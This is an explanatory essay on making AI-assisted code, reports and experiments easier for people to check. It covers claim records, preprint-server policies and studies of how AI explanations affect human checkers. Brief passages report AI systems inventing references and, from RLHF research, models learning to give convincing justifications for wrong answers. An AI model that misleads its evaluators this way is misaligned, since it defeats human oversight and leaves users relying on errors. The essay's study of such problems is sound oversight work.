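# Reducing the review burden of AI-assisted work: how to make explanations, citations and experiments checkable

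## Why checking is the bottleneck and what a check must establish

AI-assisted work is intellectual work, such as code, reports and experiments, that a person makes with an AI system or that an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps) makes largely by itself. The producer is whoever submits the work, and the checker is whoever decides whether people can rely on it. The review burden is the time the checker needs to reduce undetected errors to an accepted level. Editors, auditors and senior programmers had this burden long before language models existed, but a producer with an AI system can now turn out pages and code faster than a qualified person can review them. Fluent wording also gives the checker little help in telling which parts are wrong.

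### Output has outgrown review

The most detailed record of this inside one organisation comes from a mid-sized company that sells business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a bundle of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of that rise is due to AI. The paper's main estimate of the gain from AI use, which compares developers only with colleagues in the same month,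 is 1.46 times.

Review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The number of pull requests with no human reviewer grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew 3.1-fold.

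It is harder to say whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly, and developers did not follow their AI-authored changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some loss. That seems right, and perhaps a little generous, because a revert happens only when somebody notices an error, and fewer people were checking. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories.

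Wider samples of code show a similar pattern, with complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between those and AI-marked ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these contributors are. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI got no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

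Academic journals face a similar surge. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, examined submissions to *Organization Science*, the management journal they help to edit. The journal received 42% more submissions in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the earlier period includes a year when it was available, and the figure may understate the change. Writing quality also fell, as measured by the abstracts' average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences. The score was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Editors rejected 69.6% of the most heavily AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of those with little or no AI text.

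The journal kept screening submissions effectively, but it needed more people to do so. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to about 60, and some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. AI may not be the cause of the rejections, since the link between AI text and editors' decisions loses statistical significance when Gartenberg and colleagues compare papers by the same author. The AI text was harder to read, yet it hedged less and contained more specifics such as numbers, which a hurried reader can easily mistake for care. Conferences have also recruited more people. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence drew nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's, and that its programme committee tripled to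 28,000.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that AI tools increased developers' code output much more than the number of finished releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for hosting code, and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The cumulative gain was about 140% with interactive agents added, and about 180% with autonomous agents as well. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions meant for users) by 30%. The 30% doesn't include autonomous agents, for which the paper reports no release effect, so it is fairer to compare it with the 140% rise in commits.

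Demirer and colleagues explain it by human bottlenecks in the later stages. In their model each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (how readily one can stand in for the other) comes out at 0.25, which is low. If one stage's output grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by the factor

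(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files touched, and the observed figure was 1.51. Even if A went to infinity, the result would be only 1.59, so unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by about 59%. The paper describes its model as highly stylised and the fit as suggestive. The human effort in the model also includes coordination and design decisions, so 0.25 does not measure review alone.

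In their model, unreviewed AI output has no value, but the company that He and colleagues studied merged a good deal of it. A shortage of checking can therefore create a queue of work awaiting review, or it can go unnoticed because people check less.

### What a check establishes

Suppose a plumber says that the kitchen sink no longer leaks. That is a claim, a single statement that can be true or false by itself. To check it, the householder runs the tap for a minute and looks at the pipe under the sink. The pipe with the tap running is the artefact, which is what someone runs or inspects to check the claim. The verdict is what the check reports about the artefact, in this case "dry".

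The verdict is accurate for what was tested, which was one minute of running tap water. But if the pipe leaks only when the dishwasher drains, the claim of "no leak" is false, and running the tap ten more times will not reveal it. The fidelity gap is this difference between what is claimed and what the artefact checks.

A checker must therefore establish both that the check ran properly and that it tested the claim in question. Software does the first very well. It can report in seconds that tests passed, a proof was accepted or a link works, but it takes someone who understands the claim to judge whether the tests, the formal theorem or the linked page correspond to what the producer wrote. A fast verdict on the wrong artefact can be worse than no verdict, because the checker may think the claim has been verified.

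In AI-assisted work, this problem arises most often with explanations, citations and experiments. When an agent reports that it fixed a bug by correcting a date conversion, the checker must find out whether the code really does that and whether that is why the bug went away. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the system does or why it did it, but an unfaithful one can be just as plausible. AI systems sometimes invent references, but a real reference can also fail, because citation support requires that the source, read in context, establishes what the sentence says. An experiment's numbers may all be correct and still not answer the team's question, as when a team asks whether a tutoring program helps pupils learn but measures how long they stay logged in.

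### When checking costs less than making

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished one takes no solving skill. The checker only has to confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. Similarly, a proof certificate can be checked without anyone following the steps of the proof. The author writes the proof in a form that lets a program verify every inference, as with many of the AI-written mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the author claims to have proved.

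An open-ended report has no such rule. The checker must open the sources to tell whether a summary of the evidence is fair, and must search much as an author would to tell whether the summary omits a study that would overturn its conclusion. Checking can then take as much effort as a person would have needed to do the original work, and far more than the producer spent using an AI system.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model of where the human time goes. It splits human effort into specification (telling the AI what to do), verification (checking what comes back), correction (fixing the errors) and decomposition (cutting the task into pieces that the AI can handle). A task consists of E decisions, of which a fraction ν are new in the sense that the AI cannot guess what the person wants. Each kind of effort grows in proportion to E:

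H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here H is total human effort, and the three constants are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing. A better AI system lowers the constants, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort unless all four terms fall to zero. Liang concedes that this is "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already contain the proportionality.

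The useful part is the assumption that a person must inspect some fixed share of the output to verify it. This assumption fails when a machine can check whether the output is correct, as with code that has tests or mathematics that has formal proofs. There are four cases, depending on whether the work is novel and whether a machine can check it.

| Kind of work | Example | What remains for the person in Liang's model |
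|---|---|---|
| Familiar, machine-checkable | Routine bug fix | Very little, however large the task |
| New, machine-checkable | New algorithm with a set of tests | Mostly specification, since the AI can correct many errors against the tests |
| Familiar, not machine-checkable | Standard report | Reading the output, in proportion to its length |
| New, not machine-checkable | Frontier research, product strategy | Specification and reading, both in proportion to the task |

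The table is meant for sorting work, not for forecasting hours. Liang chose the constants in the simulations (0.05 units of effort to verify a decision in most runs, against 1 to specify a new one), and the He figures give some reason to doubt that verification always takes so small a share of the effort. The top row also applies only if the tests match the claims. If they don't, checking takes more effort than the table suggests, because someone still has to close the fidelity gap. If they do, someone has already done the work of establishing the match, and the machine can repeat the check without further human effort. Much of the practical work of reducing the review burden is finding claims in the lower half of the table that someone could move to the upper half.

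### What a minute per claim is worth

Checking a report with 120 claims takes eight hours at four minutes per claim, but two hours at one minute per claim. At the faster rate, a checker with ten hours a week can finish five such reports instead of one.

Trusting the producer's general accuracy is a poor substitute for checking. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, all 120 claims are right only about 30% of the time. Liang makes the same calculation for a 100-step task and gets 36.6%.

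But the faster check is a saving only if its miss rate, the share of real errors it lets through, is no higher. Suppose that six of the 120 claims in each report are wrong and that the four-minute check misses one of them. If the one-minute check also misses one, the checker can pass five reports a week instead of one, each still with one error. If it misses three, the five reports contain fifteen errors, and each reader of a report meets three times as many errors as before. If the accepted level was one error per report, the review burden has not fallen to two hours, because a two-hour review does not meet that level.

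False alarms also reduce the gain from a quick check. If the check wrongly flags a tenth of the 114 correct claims and each flag takes five minutes to clear, each report takes nearly an hour longer to review, and ten hours cover three reports instead of five.

Checking time is the only one of these quantities that is easy to measure. A checker who has halved the time per claim knows it by the end of the day, but a missed error goes unnoticed until someone later comes across it. Measuring the miss rate requires planting known errors in the work and counting how many the check finds.

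## Getting from the producer a list of claims with the evidence for each

Before judging a claim in finished prose, a checker has to find the evidence for it, such as the page a sentence rests on, the file that does what the summary describes, or the run that produced a number. The producer had most of this evidence open while doing the work, and so can list it beside each claim with the least effort. Asking for that list lets the checker spend their time judging the claims instead of searching.

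### What goes into a claim record

Each entry in the list, called a claim record, has six fields. The first is the exact wording of the claim, copied from the work. Paraphrases tend to be slightly weaker than the original ("can speed up" for "speeds up"), and a checker who confirms the weaker sentence has not confirmed the claim that readers will see.

The next field gives the claim's type, which is whether it concerns a system, a source or an experiment. The type determines what counts as evidence. For example, running a program can settle a claim about what the program does, but not one about what a cited article established.

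The record should locate the evidence precisely enough for a reviewer to open it in seconds, such as by file and line number, page and paragraph, or row in a results file. "See the repository" is too vague. The record should also give steps for repeating the check that another person can follow without the producer's help. For code, this can be a test that anyone can run.

Producers will probably struggle most with the field for what would show the claim false, and I expect that field to expose the most weak claims.

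In one field, the producer states what result would count against the claim, before anyone looks for one. If no result would, the claim is too vague to check, and the producer should rewrite or drop it. In the last field, the producer records who or what has checked the claim and how: a person opened the source, a script ran, or nobody has checked it.

Suppose an AI system writes this paragraph for a town library:

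> The library's search page was slow because of its cover images. The new version loads a cover only when the reader scrolls to it, which makes searches three times faster. Research shows that most visitors leave a page that takes more than three seconds to load. In a trial at two branches, loans rose 12% after the change, so the new page should go live at all fourteen.

It yields six records.

| No. | Exact wording | Type | Where the evidence is | How to repeat the check | What would show it false | Checked by |
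|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "slow because of its cover images" | System | Timing log of the old version | Run the old version with covers switched off | It is still slow | Nobody |
| 2 | "loads a cover only when the reader scrolls to it" | System | Cover-loading file, lines 40–62 | Open the page with the browser's network log on, then scroll | Covers further down load at once | Producer, by hand |
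| 3 | "makes searches three times faster" | Experiment | Output of the timing script, 200 searches | Rerun the script on both versions | The new median time is more than a third of the old one | Script |
| 4 | "most visitors leave a page that takes more than three seconds to load" | Source | None found | Open the source, once there is one | The source gives a smaller share, or measured something else | Nobody |
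| 5 | "loans rose 12% after the change" | Experiment | Loan records of both branches, eight weeks before and after | Add up the two periods | The totals give another figure | Producer, in a spreadsheet |
| 6 | "so the new page should go live at all fourteen" | Experiment | None beyond record 5 | Compare loans at the other twelve branches in the same weeks | Loans rose about as much there | Nobody |

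The paragraph reads as if all six of its claims were equally well supported, but nobody had checked three of them, and two had no evidence of their own. Record 6 is the unstated claim, implied by the word "so", that the new page caused the extra loans. The recommendation depends on this claim, and a rise at two branches cannot establish it without a comparison.

An AI system can draft the list of claims and evidence in a minute or two, and for a long report it will have to. The draft may leave out awkward claims, so the checker should pick a paragraph and see whether each factual sentence in it has an entry in the list. A producer who writes entries only for the claims that the conclusions depend on should mark the passages that have none.

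### Keeping the list sound

Suppose the timing script shows that searches are only 2.2 times faster. The producer could change record 3 to "noticeably faster" and mark it as passed, and a reviewer reading the list would not see that the original claim had failed. Freezing the claims before any check runs prevents this. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) builds this step into a procedure for checking AI-produced research. An AI agent extracts the claims word for word and freezes them as a numbered version before it calls any software. In the statistical version of the procedure, the agent also writes and freezes all the analysis code before the first run, so it cannot adjust a setting after seeing a result. If a claim needs rewording, the researcher restates it and starts a new run, and the old run stays on record. For everyday work, a dated copy of the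 list that the producer cannot edit afterwards serves the same purpose.

Ambiguous claims should be split before checking begins, because otherwise the checker can choose the reading that passes. "Three times faster" could refer to the time until the results appear or the time until the whole page, including covers, has loaded. Delaying the covers might make the results appear much sooner without making the whole page load any faster. Record 3 should therefore become two records, each with its own measurement.

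Eigner and colleagues tried this on a small mathematical claim, that the largest value of f(x) = x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The slope, (1 − x)·e^(−x), is positive before x = 1 and negative after it, so the maximum is f(1) = 1/e, or about 0.36788. The claim is therefore false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100, but true if it is a rounded figure, which covers any value from 0.365 up to but not including 0.375. The agent checked the two readings as separate claims. Two of its three mathematical programs refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while the third could not decide either. The software could not determine which reading the author intended, so whoever is responsible for the claim has to choose.

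Splitting a claim at every ambiguous word would make the list unusable. Their sensible test is to split a claim only when one reading could be true and the other false. Their other example was the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Mathematicians disagree on whether 0 is a natural number, but the claim is true either way because 6 divides 0, so it needs only one record.

The list must also show what nobody checked and how far each check went. Eigner and colleagues allow the word "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate. They use "checked on examples" when only particular cases were checked, and "numerically supported" when the evidence is approximate computation. Reports and code could use similar plain labels, such as "read the abstract only" or "ran once, on my machine". A checker with only an hour can then start with the claims that were checked least.

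There is little evidence on how much time any of this saves. Eigner and colleagues ran their procedure on two claims as an illustration and did not measure how much human time it saves or adds. The same AI system wrote the formulation for all three programs, so it could have repeated one misreading in all of them. They add a separate audit of whether each check addressed the claim as stated, but did not run it on this example.

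### What piecewise checks miss

Researchers have studied splitting arguments into parts as a way to supervise AI systems whose arguments are too long for one person to follow. In factored evaluation, different judges each assess one small part of an argument, and a fixed rule combines their answers into a verdict. Saunders and others tested this in 2020 with judges who each saw a single step. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that the method could flag some invalid arguments, but that judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a reason not to hand out the records one by one to reviewers who never see the whole piece. It is a weaker objection to using a checker who has both the list and the text.

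Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical model of why more checks are not always better. A person questions an AI system about a claim, accepts the claim after enough passed checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because people make mistakes when they check. These mistakes compound, as errors across a report's claims do. If a checker handles each sound step correctly 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a sound argument passes 89% of the time with six steps and only 55% with thirty. In practice a checker would look again at a failed record before rejecting the whole work, which removes many of these false alarms but takes time.

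Small checks can still work better than one large check if each is much easier to carry out. In one of their examples, multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), five small random checks meet the chosen error limits, while redoing the multiplication with the same effort does not. However, they assumed the figures for mental effort, and their simulations used a second AI model in place of the human checker. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. Zhang and colleagues cite later experiments, from 2022, on a different kind of help, in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

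Their guarantees also depend on having a complete set of things to check. In their example, a conference schedule must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms. If the schedule contains a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes it with probability at least 1/J, because the organiser has the full set of requirements. A report has no such set, so a random check of its claims cannot expose a fact that the producer left out.

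Suppose both trial branches had reopened after repairs in the week the new search page went live. The paragraph doesn't mention the repairs, so no record covers them, and records 2, 3 and 5 could all pass even though the recommendation is wrong. The list can also miss faulty inferences. Loans rose and the page changed, but inferring that the new page caused the rise is a separate step, and it appears in the list only if somebody writes a record for it.

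The producer can reduce both problems by adding a record for every "so", "because" and "therefore" that the argument depends on, and another listing what the work leaves out, such as failed runs, excluded data and contrary studies. The checker can verify each inference fairly quickly, but to catch omissions, someone who knows the subject still has to read the whole piece and ask what is missing.

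### Rules that put the burden on submitters

Individual checkers can ask for a list like this, and institutions that receive thousands of submissions can set conditions for everyone who submits. A well-known recent example is arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked AI output. His examples, reported in Research Information, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note to fill in a table with real numbers. He argues that readers cannot trust anything in such a paper.

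The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). He said that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", and that this requirement typically ends after three such papers. He also presented the policy as stricter enforcement of existing standards. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

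arXiv does not ask for evidence behind each claim. It penalises a failure that is cheap to prove, and authors can avoid the penalty by opening every reference and rereading the text. All co-authors normally share the responsibility, which gives each of them a reason to look.

arXiv added a limit on volume on 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement, calls it a stopgap. Submissions had nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, gives the details: each author may submit two papers per calendar month, and rejected papers count because they take moderators' time too. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a large group can still submit a great deal.

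NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has left more of the work to its reviewers, and in 2025 it told them to flag hallucinated references. The sarcastically titled blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes the conference's response after such references were found in its papers. NeurIPS argued that even if AI use had put incorrect references into 1.1% of papers, the content of those papers would not necessarily be invalid. For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

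Even if that is true, Dietterich can still be right about the burden. A bad reference does not refute a theorem, but readers can no longer assume that the authors checked the rest, so they have to verify claims they would otherwise have trusted.

Software projects face the same choice with pull requests. The maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, explains that the code was not necessarily bad, but nobody had time to review a change of that size, and the maintainers found AI-written code more taxing to review than human code. He recommends that authors supply four things with every change:

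- what it does and why, in one or two sentences
- proof that it works, such as passed tests, screenshots or logs
- how risky it is and which parts AI wrote
- one or two places where a human reviewer should look

This scheme is close to a claim record for code, but it has no field for what would show the change to be wrong. Its last item saves time when the author is candid, but can steer the reviewer away from the weak part when the author is careless. Osmani writes that the most successful teams have settled on the scheme, but he gives no data on whether it shortens reviews.

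### Objections and the evidence so far

Such rules may harm honest newcomers the most. An established researcher can return from a year's ban with papers that journals were going to accept anyway, but a first-time author with no publications could stay out far longer. arXiv already requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established researcher. A junior co-author may also be punished for a reference that someone else added.

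The high standard of proof and the right to appeal partly address this concern. Researchers also don't need standing in a field to confirm that a cited paper exists, and some experienced authors fail to do it too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a prominent professor at New York University publicly apologised for fabricated references in a NeurIPS paper he co-authored. The monthly limit hardly affects someone with one paper to post. The case for leniency is strongest after the ban, when a rule that depends on acceptance elsewhere favours people with a track record.

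Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) finds that peer review does not reliably catch invented citations, and puts the computing cost of one large automated scan at about $0.04 per paper. At that price, scanning all of arXiv's September submissions would cost about $1,600. People would still have to confirm each flagged paper, and Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools do not stay useful for long because AI tools change and users adapt.

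The more serious objection is that producers can fake compliance. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis compares correct reference details to the props of a cargo cult, which make a study look scientific without making it so. AI tools can supply correct details. Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from dedicated academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent a paper, because they retrieve real ones and verify each reference with ordinary code. But a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a retracted study of China's space industry whose references included a Chinese government policy document on eye health.

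A claim record is open to the same abuse, since an AI system can fill in all six fields as easily as it wrote the paragraph. But some fields are easy to test. If a record gives a page and a passage, the checker can see whether the passage is there and bears on the claim. If ten of sixty records are fake and the checker opens ten at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 86%. If only one is fake, the chance falls to 17%, so spot checks are much better at discouraging widespread faking than at catching a single bad entry. The field for who checked the claim is the easiest to fake, and its main use is to make a named person answerable for a false entry.

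Submissions to arXiv show no sign of slowing so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October 2026, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September, compared with the roughly 3% monthly growth that would double submissions in two years. One month is a short test, and the total might have been higher without the limit. The count also doesn't show whether authors now check their references more carefully, which was the purpose of the ban.

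## Choosing what to show the person who checks

A claim record lists where the evidence is, but somebody still has to decide what to show the checker. Suppose the claim is that a conservation trial cut the share of capercaillie (a large woodland grouse) nests lost to predators from 53% to 22%. The checker could get the whole article, the three paragraphs that best match the claim, an AI system's explanation of why the claim is right, a pair of explanations for and against the claim, or a chat window for asking an AI system questions. Experiments with people show that this choice affects how long a check takes and how many errors the checker misses.

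### The full source, passages or an AI explanation

The most direct comparison comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They recruited 162 members of the US public and randomly assigned 54 to each of three groups. Everyone judged answers that an AI model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The five answers per article covered the study's location, the technology, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

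On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. The model's real answers had all been right, so the researchers had to ask it for plausible wrong ones. For the capercaillie article, the wrong main finding was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

Only one group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that BM25, a standard search formula, ranked closest in wording to the answer. The last group saw an explanation written by a language model.

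| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment (correct judgments only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Miss rate (wrong answers accepted) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| False alarm rate (correct answers rejected) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The first three rows are published averages, and the last two follow from them. Both accuracy and acceptance include the correct answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. If m is the miss rate,

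accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (1 − m) − 0.3 × m = 0.3 − 0.6m

For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so m is about 0.6.

Explanations were fastest, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people checked, because someone who accepted every answer without looking would have been right 70% of the time. On the wrong answers, the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups. Its members were just as confident in their judgments as everyone else, so they didn't realize they were missing more errors. They didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the passages or the article, but they did place more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.3 and 4.1.

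Checking against passages instead of full articles saved more than a quarter of the time with little loss of accuracy, but people rejected more correct answers. If the same rates and times applied to the 120-claim report with six errors, a checker using full articles would take about 92 minutes and miss one or two errors. With passages, the checker would take 66 minutes and miss about one, but would reject 18 correct claims instead of 10. Looking up every rejected claim in the full source would add about 18 minutes, leaving a saving of only eight. With explanations, the checker would take 51 minutes and miss three or four errors. The real miss rates could well be higher, since people who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one.

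In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues found that the kind of answer also mattered. For short answers, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A three-paragraph passage can easily leave out part of what a summary draws on.

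The study's set-up limits what it shows about explanations. The researchers told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong. (The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations.) But the participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The 60% miss rate therefore applies to one-sided justifications presented as checks. A model told to look for errors, or to quote evidence without giving a verdict, might have done less harm. The study is also limited because the participants were not experts and had little at stake.

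The instruction to justify is probably not the whole cause, because an earlier experiment found the same problem with a neutral question. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false, with different kinds of help. An early version of ChatGPT answered the question of whether each claim was true, explained its answer, and was right 78% of the time. People who read its explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim and were right 74% of the time, while people who read ten Wikipedia passages took 2.53 minutes and were right 73% of the time. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers' accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 54% for people with passages and 49% for people with no help.

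### When an explanation makes checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose a navigation program labels a route as toll-free. A map showing the route and all toll roads lets the driver check this at a glance. A paragraph about how the program weighs cost against travel time may be accurate, but it doesn't help the driver check whether the route has tolls.

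They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If a claim depends on reading forty pages with good judgement, no paragraph can replace the reading. But the producer can sometimes split off the parts of the claim that a checker can verify quickly.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. They can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves or verify the answer, perhaps using the explanation. Under this account, if working through the explanation takes as much effort as the task itself, people will accept wrong answers as often as they would without it. Over-reliance should fall when the explanation makes the answer easier to verify, provided that being right matters enough to the person.

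In the CSIRO results, explanations made it easier to reach a decision but not to find out whether the answer was right, because people couldn't consult the article. The passages let them compare the answer with the article's own words. Designers of review screens should therefore ask whether a screen makes it easier to check the answer or only to decide, since either kind will look successful in any measurement of time.

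Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure whether a justification helps. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right or wrong and whether a rater judges it correctly without the justification. They then show the justification and record the share of correct judgments in each group. The score is the plain average:

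v = ¼ × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A rater who accepts everything scores 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, so the average is 0.5, however accurate the model is. A simpler version averages the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers accepted. For the CSIRO groups, this average is 82% with the full article, 82% with passages and 69% with explanations. The gap between explanations and the other two is far wider than in the overall accuracy figures.

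Zhu and colleagues tested justifications with 19 undergraduates judging answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The sample is too small to show that the justifications reduced accuracy, but they gave little help to people who could already do the mathematics.

The rest of the study used AI raters, which had agreed moderately well with the students. More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing justifications. The hardest group to judge was wrong answers that had looked right without a justification. For one model at an intermediate stage of training, raters rejected 71.7% of this group on school arithmetic problems. After the model was trained further on people's preferences between answers,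 they rejected 60.2%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) had already given a reason to expect this. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters approve of, and concluded that an imperfect training reward teaches models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answer is wrong. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward for correctness. Its answers improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A right answer takes longer to check when its explanation is unconvincing, but a convincing explanation of a wrong answer leads the checker to accept an error.

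Zhu and colleagues found that adding new information to a justification made errors easier to detect, but rewording it or adding words that matched the model's actual confidence did not. For mathematics, they compared each answer with other solutions from the same model and rewrote the justification to highlight the disagreements. For factual questions, they added the results of outside fact-checking. These findings fit Fok and Weld's argument, although the gains were measured with AI raters and no human trial has confirmed them yet.

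### Getting people to use the evidence

Evidence doesn't help a checker who never opens it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The survey included an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always check. About a quarter mentioned comparing the result with other sources.

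The answers resemble the cost-benefit account. People said they check when the topic is important, when the result is for work, or when an error would embarrass them. Those who don't check said they trust the tool, use it only for unimportant things, or think checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew.

These figures are self-reported, so actual checking may well be less common. The most worrying group is the 11% who said they check when something looks suspicious. That works for absurd results, but Kelley and colleagues point out that people may skip the check when errors are hard to spot. The wrong CSIRO answers were hard to spot because the researchers had edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail.

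Of the remedies designers have tried for over-reliance, warnings are the easiest to add. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred direct advice to double-check, although some wanted to know how. The survey measured which wording people liked, not whether it made them check better. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" reduced trust and improved accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with Zhu's tests, in which confidence wording failed. One possible reason is that a hedge slows people down even when it doesn't help them identify which answer is wrong.

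Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own judgment first. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, this "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance but doesn't improve people's ability to tell when to rely on the AI. In other words, people rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones. Forcing may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

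Showing people more material does not reliably help either. In Si's experiment, people who saw both the passages and the explanation relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw only the explanation, but they did no better than people who saw only the passages.

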